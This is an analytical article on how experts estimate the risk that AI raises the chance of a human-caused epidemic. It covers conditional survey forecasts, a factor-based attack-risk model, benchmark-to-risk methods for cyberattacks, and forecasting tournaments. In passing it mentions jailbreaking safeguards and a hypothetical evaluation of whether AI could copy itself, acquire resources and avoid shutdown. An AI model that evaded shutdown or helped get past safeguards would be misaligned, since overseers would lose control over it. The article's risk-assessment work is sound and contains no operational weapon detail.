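Participants estimated how likely an epidemic would be in a world where AI had passed the test by early 2026. Such a world would probably differ from the expected one in many other ways, so the 1.2-percentage-point difference between 0.3% and 1.5% is not an estimate of how much skill at troubleshooting virology experiments would by itself add to the yearly risk.

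Alexander's question about the economy and the election is misleading for a similar reason. In the survey, the skill being tested could itself help an attacker, but a model passing the test is also evidence that AI is advancing quickly. Fast progress might bring other dangers, such as models that can plan long projects.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, AI as a whole advances quickly in 100 and at an ordinary pace in 900. Models pass the virology test by early 2026 in 80 of the fast futures and 20 of the ordinary ones. Learning that models have passed therefore raises the chance of being in a fast future from 10% to 80%.

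Now suppose that the skill the test measures makes no difference to the risk of an epidemic. The yearly risk is 1.8% in every fast future and 0.1% in every ordinary one, for other reasons. Then

overall risk = (100 × 1.8% + 900 × 0.1%) / 1,000 = 0.27%

risk if models pass = (80 × 1.8% + 20 × 0.1%) / 100 = 1.46%

These round to 0.3% and 1.5%, the survey's two medians, even though the skill has no effect at all. Other assumptions give almost the same pair of forecasts:

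| Effect of the skill on yearly risk | Risk without the skill, fast future | Risk without the skill, ordinary future | Overall forecast | Forecast if models pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.27% | 1.46% |
| Adds 0.5 points | 1.2% | 0.15% | 0.31% | 1.49% |
| Adds 1.33 points | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.30% | 1.50% |

Readers therefore cannot tell from the two forecasts alone whether the skill is harmless or causes nearly all the danger. The effect in the last row is larger than 1.2 points, because the overall forecast already includes the 100 futures in which models have the skill.

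Probably no expert believes the top row, since advice on failed experiments would presumably help at least some attackers. But the true effect could lie almost anywhere between the rows, and participants probably disagreed about where.

A conditional forecast also depends on how the participant expects companies and governments to react. If AI passed an alarming test in early 2026, they would have about two years to respond before 2028. A participant who expected them to respond well would give a lower forecast than one who expected no response, even if both agreed on how dangerous the skill was. The lower forecast would understate what the skill could do without new defenses.

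This is reasonable if the aim is to decide how worried to be, because everything a test result implies is then relevant. In their work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues tell experts to consider what broader capabilities they can infer from a model's score. They would prefer to map capability directly to risk but consider this infeasible because the links are too complex. The resulting number can mislead someone who uses it to predict what would happen if a developer removed the skill or restricted access to the model. That is a causal question, and the inferred capabilities may remain after the change.

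### What happened after AI passed the test

The condition was met sooner than most participants expected. In April 2025 SecureBio announced that leading AI systems could outperform virologists with doctorates on the test, and SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. TIME then reported that human-caused pandemics might be five times more likely than a year earlier, because the experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, which it now had.

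That step assumes that the real event matched the one participants had imagined. A participant in January 2025 who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 had to imagine several years of progress happening early. By April, the same person could see that a model had scored high on the test, but that little else had changed since January. They could reasonably raise their forecast by less than their survey answer implied, or decide that the test had been easier for AI than it seemed.

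The later survey of 77 people gives some indication of how opinion changed. The Forecasting Research Institute began planning it after the nonprofit Active Site approached it in August 2025, months after the o3 result. The definition of the event was slightly broader than before, because an outbreak in 2028 could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage. The new median was 0.3%, but it should have been around 1.5% or higher if forecasters had moved to the earlier conditional figure.

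The comparison is imperfect because the later panel had a different makeup, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and some of them may not have known about the o3 result. The institute had told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a much better test of whether they changed their minds as they had said they would. Still, the later median does not support the claim that informed people's estimate of the risk had risen fivefold.

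Sixty-five of the same 77 people answered again after learning the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which access to language models had not significantly helped novices. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The drop reflects what the forecasters had learned, since the trial had not changed what models could do or how determined attackers were.

A randomized trial like this solves part of the causal problem, because a difference in success between the groups is an effect of the model. The median forecast in the institute's survey was a 1.3% risk if half of the participants in such a trial succeeded at its core laboratory tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. The higher figure is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for the case in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The tasks differ, so the agreement is loose, but it suggests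 that the earlier figure was not peculiar to one group of experts. Both surveys still rely on judgment for the step from laboratory success to an epidemic.

### What the survey says about safeguards

For the questions on safeguards, participants assumed that AI had already enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. They then estimated how the risk would change if governments and companies took certain measures.

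One measure would require frontier models, the most advanced ones, to be proprietary with closed weights, and would require developers to add safeguards against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into giving answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Under the other measure, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check who their customers are and whether an order looks suspicious. According to TIME, the law did not require companies to screen orders when the survey was published.

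With both measures in place, the median expert's forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points by which the forecast had exceeded the baseline, or about nine-tenths. They also brought the risk in the 10% scenario close to the baseline.

Participants assumed closed weights as well as safeguards when they gave these forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute does not mention this in every description of the result. The paper's abstract mentions only "LLM safeguards" and mandatory screening. The key findings in the institute's memo refer to "anti-jailbreaking measures", and the memo mentions closed weights only further down, where it describes the scenario. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably think that experts expected refusals and filters to reduce the risk, and that a developer could add these to a model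 and still publish its weights.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% combines three changes: closing the weights, protecting against jailbreaks and screening orders. It is therefore not a measure of the danger of open weights, and the published medians do not show how much of the fall comes from closing the weights.

There is a good reason to combine closed weights with protection against jailbreaks, because each depends on the other. Users can retrain an open model, so protections on it may not last long. A closed model without protections would answer dangerous questions for anyone with an account. But this dependence also makes it hard to say how much risk each change removes, as two invented respondents illustrate:

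| Measures in place | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Closed weights only | 1.15% | 1.24% |
| Jailbreak protections only | 1.20% | 1.22% |
| Closed weights and jailbreak protections | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| Screening of orders only | 0.80% | 0.45% |
| All three | 0.40% | 0.40% |

Both respondents would give the survey the same answers, 1.25% with no measures and 0.4% with all of them, but they disagree about openness. Respondent A thinks that closing the weights lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points without jailbreak protections and by 0.5 points with them. Respondent B thinks that screening DNA orders accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and that once screening is in place, closing the weights and adding protections together lower the risk by only 0.05 points. Respondent A might want governments to restrict open models, while Respondent B might prefer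 that they focus on companies that sell DNA.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask about each combination, or at least about closed and open weights with everything else held fixed.

The distinction between condition and cause applies to these forecasts too. If the major economies had all agreed to make screening compulsory, they would probably have taken other biosecurity precautions as well, such as watching more closely for outbreaks. A participant who pictured such a world might give a low forecast partly because of those other precautions. Participants were told to assume that the measures were in place, but they may still have imagined how governments came to adopt them.

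### Doubts about the sample

People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity often already think the subject is important, and they may rate the risk higher than other biologists would. A reader raised this concern about the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organizers replied that confidentiality prevented them from naming participants' institutions, but they acknowledged that several of their recruitment channels had close links to work on existential risk or to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to catastrophic risks.

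The makeup of the 2025 panel partly addresses this concern, since it also included molecular biology faculty and synthetic biologists, who had less obvious reason to be alarmed about AI. The superforecasters' results were similar, which is a further check because the researchers chose them for their record on geopolitical questions rather than their interest in epidemics. But the groups could also have agreed because the superforecasters had little direct knowledge and deferred to published expert opinion.

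The likely effect on the estimates depends on what the recruits were worried about. If they overestimated every kind of biological risk by a factor of two, correcting for this would halve both the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates and leave the fivefold increase unchanged. If they were worried about AI in particular, the fivefold increase would be too large.

### Doubts about the wording

"Human-caused" covers more than terrorism. The Forecasting Research Institute defined the term in its later survey to include accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak. If participants in the first survey read it the same way, part of the 0.3% comes from accidents that a chatbot may hardly affect. If accidents make up 0.1 percentage points of the baseline and stay constant, the estimated risk of a deliberate epidemic rises from 0.2% to 1.4%, a sevenfold increase rather than a fivefold one. News coverage blurred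 the category further. TIME wrote of "pandemics", although an epidemic could meet the survey's definition without spreading around the world.

Some biological questions are also hard to word clearly. Righetti, who worked on both the 2025 survey and a separate risk model, describes such a problem in a survey that accompanied the model. Respondents estimated the probability that someone already knows of a pathogen design that could start an epidemic. The answers clustered at two extremes, among both experts and superforecasters. Some people who gave a probability above 95% cited past pandemic strains such as COVID-19 as proof, although these would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Many also seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, as they were meant to. Righetti gave the answers little weight, which seems reasonable because respondents may have interpreted the question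 differently.

A threshold of 100,000 deaths also does not distinguish an epidemic that just passes it from one that kills 100 million people. Righetti therefore used the 2025 survey to ask how deadly a human-caused epidemic would be. Forecasters, especially the experts, thought one with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the record of natural epidemics would imply. Righetti suggests that a virus that deadly may be much harder to design on purpose. The answers imply that participants did not simply assume the worst, which is some reassurance for critics who might suspect the panel of alarmism.

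In an interview with TIME, Rosenberg, who heads the institute, responded to the broader doubts about forecasting rare events. He and the other authors defended the overall direction of the results more than the exact numbers, and he thought the abilities AI was about to gain might make a human-caused epidemic noticeably more likely. The direction is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether the baseline is 0.3% or a tenth of that. Policymakers weighing the risk against the benefits of open models also need an estimate of how large the risk is.

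## Risk models built from expert estimates

An insurer can estimate next year's losses from bicycle theft by multiplying the number of bicycles it insures by the share stolen in a year and by the average price. With 10,000 bicycles, a theft rate of 2% and a price of $500, the estimate is $100,000, and anyone who doubts it can say which of the three numbers looks wrong.

Engineers estimate the chance of a rare disaster by splitting it into smaller failures and giving each a probability. Jackson and colleagues trace this practice to a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of catastrophic reactor failure. A risk model of a man-made epidemic does the same with the steps an attacker would have to complete. Most of the numbers still come from expert judgment, but each expert answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one.

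### Six factors

The main example is the model that Righetti built at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The formula is

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

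| Factor | Meaning | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of people with a given education and enough money | High |
| L | Share of them who could make a virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| O | Share of those who would also succeed outside it, without anyone stopping them | Medium |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| E | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low |
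| D | Deaths if it does | High |

The ratings in the last column are Righetti's own. Statistics on degrees and wealth give a fairly good value for A. For O, the comparisons include 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 2 of which at least injured the target, and 23 elaborate heists, 18 of which succeeded. These comparisons suggest that O lies between 6% and 78%.

R is harder to estimate because so few people have tried. Past cases involving biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. If attempts were as common as known assassination attempts on US presidents, the rate would be about 0.1. Answers in the 2025 survey went as high as 100. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and chose 0.03, with a 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3.

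The value of E, one of the six factors, is based largely on private conversations with specialists. The report omits the details for security reasons, which is sensible but means readers can't check the value.

### From 0.15% to 1.05% a year

In the main AI scenario, a randomized trial has found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a panel of national security judges has rated AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". Nobody in the scenario has added new safeguards in response.

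Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. Arrows show what changes between the baseline and the AI scenario. The figures in the fourth and last rows are products of the published values.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
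|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get through in practice (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts a year per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

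Adding the three groups gives 0.0081 attacks a year at the baseline and 0.0568 in the AI scenario. About 20% of attacks would become epidemics (E), and an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people (D). Multiplying attacks by E gives results close to the published probabilities, but multiplying by D as well gives about twice the published deaths.

| | Baseline, multiplied out | Baseline, published (90% range) | AI scenario, multiplied out | AI scenario, published (90% range) |
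|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 124,000 | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 1.13 million | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.14% | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Deaths a year | 4,100 | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 28,400 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The report's summary tables label O as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. Another table calls the same factor a success rate, and the text gives PhDs the highest value because they seem better able to overcome the obstacles. Taking the label literally would give about 306,000 capable people at the baseline instead of 89,000, and a yearly risk of about 2.7% in the AI scenario instead of 1.05%.

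The value of O also varies across the tables and text. For science graduates, it is 26% in some tables and 33% in another, while the text uses 50% for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Using 50% for both less trained groups would raise the baseline only to 0.20%, but the AI scenario to almost 2%.

### Why the published figures do not multiply exactly

Righetti's published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. The report gives the median result and a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

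The median of a product generally differs from the product of the medians. Suppose that each of two independent factors has a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 10. Each has a median of 1, so multiplying the medians gives 1. But the product has only a 36% chance of being 1. It has a 48% chance of being 10 and a 16% chance of being 100, so its median is 10 and its mean is 21.16. Each factor has a mean of 4.6, and because the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives exactly 21.16.

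Medians also can't simply be added together. The report puts the median yearly chance of an attack at 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for other people. These sum to 0.5%, but the figure for all three groups together is 1%. The risk from any one group may be much higher than its median, so the median for the total tends to exceed the sum of the medians.

Most of the gap in deaths probably comes from D, which has a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. If D follows a lognormal distribution, that range implies a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Lognormal distributions are a common choice for quantities that are never negative but can be many times larger than usual. The published value of 2.5 million therefore looks like a mean, while the final estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is a median.

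This matters when comparing a technology's risk with its benefits. The report describes the rise from 2,000 to 14,000 as 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, but an expected value is a mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, their published ranges imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000, an increase of about 50,000. The same applies to the probabilities. Someone who thinks the whole 90% range represents the uncertainty fairly should put the chance of an epidemic at about 0.35% at the baseline and 2.6% in the AI scenario.

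These averages depend heavily on the worst cases. For epidemics in general, most of the estimates Righetti compared put average deaths between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### What drives the increase

In the AI scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold. This is because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and AI only doubles their success in the laboratory. PhDs make up about a sixth of capable people at the baseline, but under the model's assumptions they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try.

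Changing the factors one step at a time shows how much of the increase comes from the trial result itself:

| Changes made so far | Chance of an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success also doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people also become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

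The trial would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The other two rest on Righetti's judgment that help for graduates would probably help PhDs too, and that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI had made success more likely. Both are plausible, but the second accounts for nearly half of the increase, and good evidence is hardest to get on how many people would attempt an attack.

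By contrast, the AI help with planning in the scenario does not affect the calculation. Righetti leaves O unchanged, assuming that two effects cancel out. AI would help with practical obstacles, but the people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less able than those who can succeed without it.

Raising two factors together has a much larger effect than raising either alone. In the report's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year when science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 when their willingness rises to one attempt per million people a year. When both rise, the median exceeds 100,000. A study that measured only skill would not capture this combined effect if better tools also attracted more attackers.

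Righetti expects 32% of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort to continue for three months, and 8% to continue for a year. An AI model that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore reach few of them. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

### The reviewers

Because so many of the values are one person's judgment, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates in March and April 2025. Each expert received $1,000 and each superforecaster $400 for about five hours of work. Righetti chose experts who were easy to recruit but looked for people whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, who had given high-quality answers in its 2025 survey.

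The reviewers read a draft that explained the model and Righetti's reasoning. They gave low and high values for each factor, saw the results these values implied, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. Afterward they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own.

| | Righetti's estimate (90% range) | Reviewers' medians (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
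| Baseline chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) |
| The same in the AI scenario | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Baseline deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| The same in the AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers had the author's reasoning in front of them. People who see a number before giving their own tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. The 2025 survey avoided this anchor, but its participants had less information about the model, a trade-off Righetti acknowledges. The reviewers made quick estimates before they reached the detailed evidence, and comparing those with their final answers would give some idea of how much the draft influenced them.

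The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians show. For several factors, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The six experts on their own put the number of capable people in the AI scenario at 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. Three reviewers argued against raising the estimated willingness to attack, one of them because it seemed too speculative.

Righetti's estimate of 0.15% is close to the 2025 survey's median of 0.3%, but the two share some of their evidence, because several of the model's factors draw on other answers from the same survey. Righetti says the estimate was made before the median was known, and suggests that it is lower partly because it leaves out laboratory accidents. But it also counts smaller epidemics, which should make it higher.

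The reviewers' uncertainty grew at each stage of the calculation. Their typical range covered about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths. It would have grown faster if errors never canceled. When independent factors with lognormal ranges are multiplied, the width of the combined range in orders of magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squared widths. For PhDs, Righetti's range for laboratory success covers one order of magnitude and the range for willingness covers two. Together they cover √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 172.

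The same calculation shows that even a laboratory trial that measured the PhDs' success rate exactly would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 172 to a factor of 100, because the number of PhDs who want to attack would remain just as uncertain.

### From benchmark scores to risk

Benchmark scores are cheaper than laboratory trials and available for almost every new model, but a high score is not itself a risk estimate. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, have tried to derive risk estimates from these scores. Their early work, led by Malcolm Murray, used scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fuller method that Murray and colleagues later published covers the whole path from an attacker's first attempt to the resulting damage.

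The experts estimate each factor at about five levels of benchmark difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them. Suppose the experts put the chance of completing one step of an attack at 30% if AI can solve tasks up to the second level, and at 50% if it can solve tasks up to the third. The analysts would then assign 40% to a new model halfway between those levels, without convening another panel.

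*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one of the models. Simulated experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

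In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. The expected damage rose significantly further under the assumption that AI could reliably solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase across all scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. A policy aimed only at unskilled attackers would therefore miss part of the modeled risk.

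The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because AI can at most double the success rate of a step that already succeeds half the time, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

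The method makes the gap between a benchmark score and a risk estimate visible, but relating the two still takes expert judgment. For example, simulated experts doubted that a model able to solve everything in Cybench would be equally useful in real attacks, because the tasks come from hacking competitions. Once models solve all of a benchmark, their scores also can't reflect any further increase in risk. Murray and colleagues therefore choose benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. As models improve, someone has to find new benchmarks and estimate again how scores relate to risk.

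Records of cybercrime damage can show whether the estimates are badly wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the recorded damage barely changes, there is good reason to revise the model. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks only puts an upper limit on the risk.

### What splitting a risk gains and loses

Two people who put the yearly risk at 0.1% and 1% may not know why they disagree. If they both fill in the same model, they may find that they agree about laboratory skill but differ tenfold on how many people want to cause an epidemic. Another laboratory trial would then be unlikely to settle their disagreement. Righetti's model is available as an online calculator, so readers can replace any value they reject.

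Splitting the estimate also helps in choosing defenses, because it allows comparisons that a single overall probability can't support. A measure that halved O for every group would halve the modeled risk. One that prevented AI from helping anyone except PhDs would cut the risk in the AI scenario from 1.14% to about 0.28%, using the multiplied-out figures.

However, a model includes only the paths its authors thought of. Suppose one route to an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so that the whole route succeeds 12.5% of the time. If attackers can also try an independent second route that works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

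1 − (1 − 0.125) × (1 − 0.10) = 21%

Leaving out the second route therefore misses about two-fifths of the risk. Analysts can add a "leak" term to allow for routes they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They acknowledge that an expert asked a broader question might have allowed for such routes without naming them. Jackson and colleagues consider unlisted routes a serious difficulty for AI in general. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is easier for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system.

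Finer splitting can also combine estimates that rest on incompatible assumptions. One expert may estimate the first step while picturing a slow, careful attacker, and another may estimate the second while picturing a hasty one. Each estimate may be reasonable, but multiplying them gives a probability that fits neither attacker. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when they have data on how often the whole step succeeds, or when choosing its parts would introduce more error than splitting removes.

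The factors may also depend on each other. If 10% of people could complete a first step and 10% a second, only 1% would complete both if the two skills were unrelated, but 10% would if the same people could do both. Ignoring this dependence makes long chains of steps look less likely than they are, an error Righetti warned the reviewers about as the "multiple-stage fallacy". Reviewers can avoid it by estimating how likely the second step is for someone who has already completed the first. That is hard in practice, and one reviewer found success in the laboratory and success outside it too intertwined to separate.

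A Bayesian network, a diagram that specifies how the probability of each event depends on the events before it, can represent such links explicitly. But every link requires more estimates from experts, and Jackson and colleagues note that reliable estimates are hard to obtain. SaferAI uses a Bayesian network but leaves out some links, including the one between a higher chance of success and more people attempting attacks. Righetti's adjustment for willingness is a rough substitute for that link.

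A figure such as 1.05% also suggests more precision than the evidence supports, given a published range of 0.15% to 12.75%. Another approach, which Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, sorts risks into broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude. A band from 0.1% to 1% would include both Righetti's baseline and the 2025 survey's, which seems fair because the evidence is hardly enough to distinguish them. But the reviewers' 0.6% for the AI scenario would also fall in that band and Righetti's 1.05% in the next one up, even though these two estimates are no further apart than the baselines.

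## Disagreement between experts and superforecasters

Biosecurity experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the 2025 survey. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to debate threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind. Some possible causes of such a split are gaps in evidence that researchers could fill, but others might remain however much new data they collect.

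### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or threats to humanity in general. It had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams. Each team wrote a shared page with the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. In the later stages superforecasters and experts debated each other, and everyone could revise their forecasts until the end.

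The organizers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, reports that the organizers gave prizes for good written reasons. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, so participants also had to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert in the field | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
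|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| A natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, so they reflect opinion in 2022, not current estimates of the risk from AI. The biological figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams, who later led the 2025 survey. The forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity come to about 0.01% and 0.04% a year if spread evenly over the rest of the century. They are far below the later figure of 0.3% because they concern about 800 million deaths rather than 100,000.

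The groups disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes. Compared with superforecasters, experts thought an engineered pathogen was almost four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity and a hundred times as likely to cause extinction. The two groups agreed in 2025, perhaps partly because they were forecasting a much less extreme outcome, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

Their agreement about natural pathogens is less certain than it appears. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey that produced the 0.85% figure, down from 14 in the first one. In the main tournament, the organizers also asked for the probability of a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was more than twice the median superforecaster's for both natural pathogens (8.14% and 3.63%) and engineered ones (10.25% and 4%).

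The organizers feared that a debate about catastrophic pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so they put those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for reasons. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen by about a factor of ten, while the experts slightly raised theirs. Participants were not allowed to debate the question, so a failure of persuasion does not explain this divergence.

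Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did argue about AI, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would be able to embarrass them over a forecast about 2100. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants instead blame fatigue, since they had been forecasting for months by the time the two groups met.

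### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject, the risk from AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes how 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists suggested by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

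At the start of the project, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that such a finding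 would raise the skeptics' forecast from 0.1% to 1%. But the skeptics gave it only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their minds. For a typical pair of opponents, resolving one of the top cruxes would on average close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed much more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. They gave nearly the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well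 as extinction, so these figures do not show that the groups nearly agreed about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps than skeptics did.

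The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence about opinion in general. Their reluctance to change their minds may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with their opponents, and only about 34% of them reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

### Surveys that asked about something else

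Older surveys of weapons experts produced much higher estimates. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) polled 85 specialists for the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On average, they put the chance of a biological attack within ten years at 32.6%. At a constant rate, that is about 3.9% a year, or 13 times the 2025 survey's 0.3% baseline.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the surveys asked. Lugar asked about an attack, which need not kill many people, while the 2025 survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Lugar's headline figures were also averages, which a few high estimates can raise. CBS News reported an average of 16.4% for a nuclear attack within five years, but the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) gives a median of 10%.

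People who repeat such figures can also change their meaning. A passage quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024) describes the 32.6% as the probability of an attack on the United States, although Lugar asked about an attack anywhere in the world. The same passage notes that 62% of respondents put the probability of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much spending on defense as the bottom. A 2015 Delphi study of biosecurity experts by Boddie and colleagues also found wide disagreement about the likelihood of a large biological attack.

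The largest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study run in late 2025 by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. The experts gave one category, "weapons and cyberattacks", a mean probability of catastrophe above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, which again looks far higher than 0.3%.

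In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The category also covers malware and chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons. An expert could accept the 0.3% yearly risk of a man-made epidemic, about 1.5% over five years, and reach 10% by adding an 8.6% chance of an extremely expensive cyberattack. The published figure would be the same if another expert reached 10% from biological risks alone.

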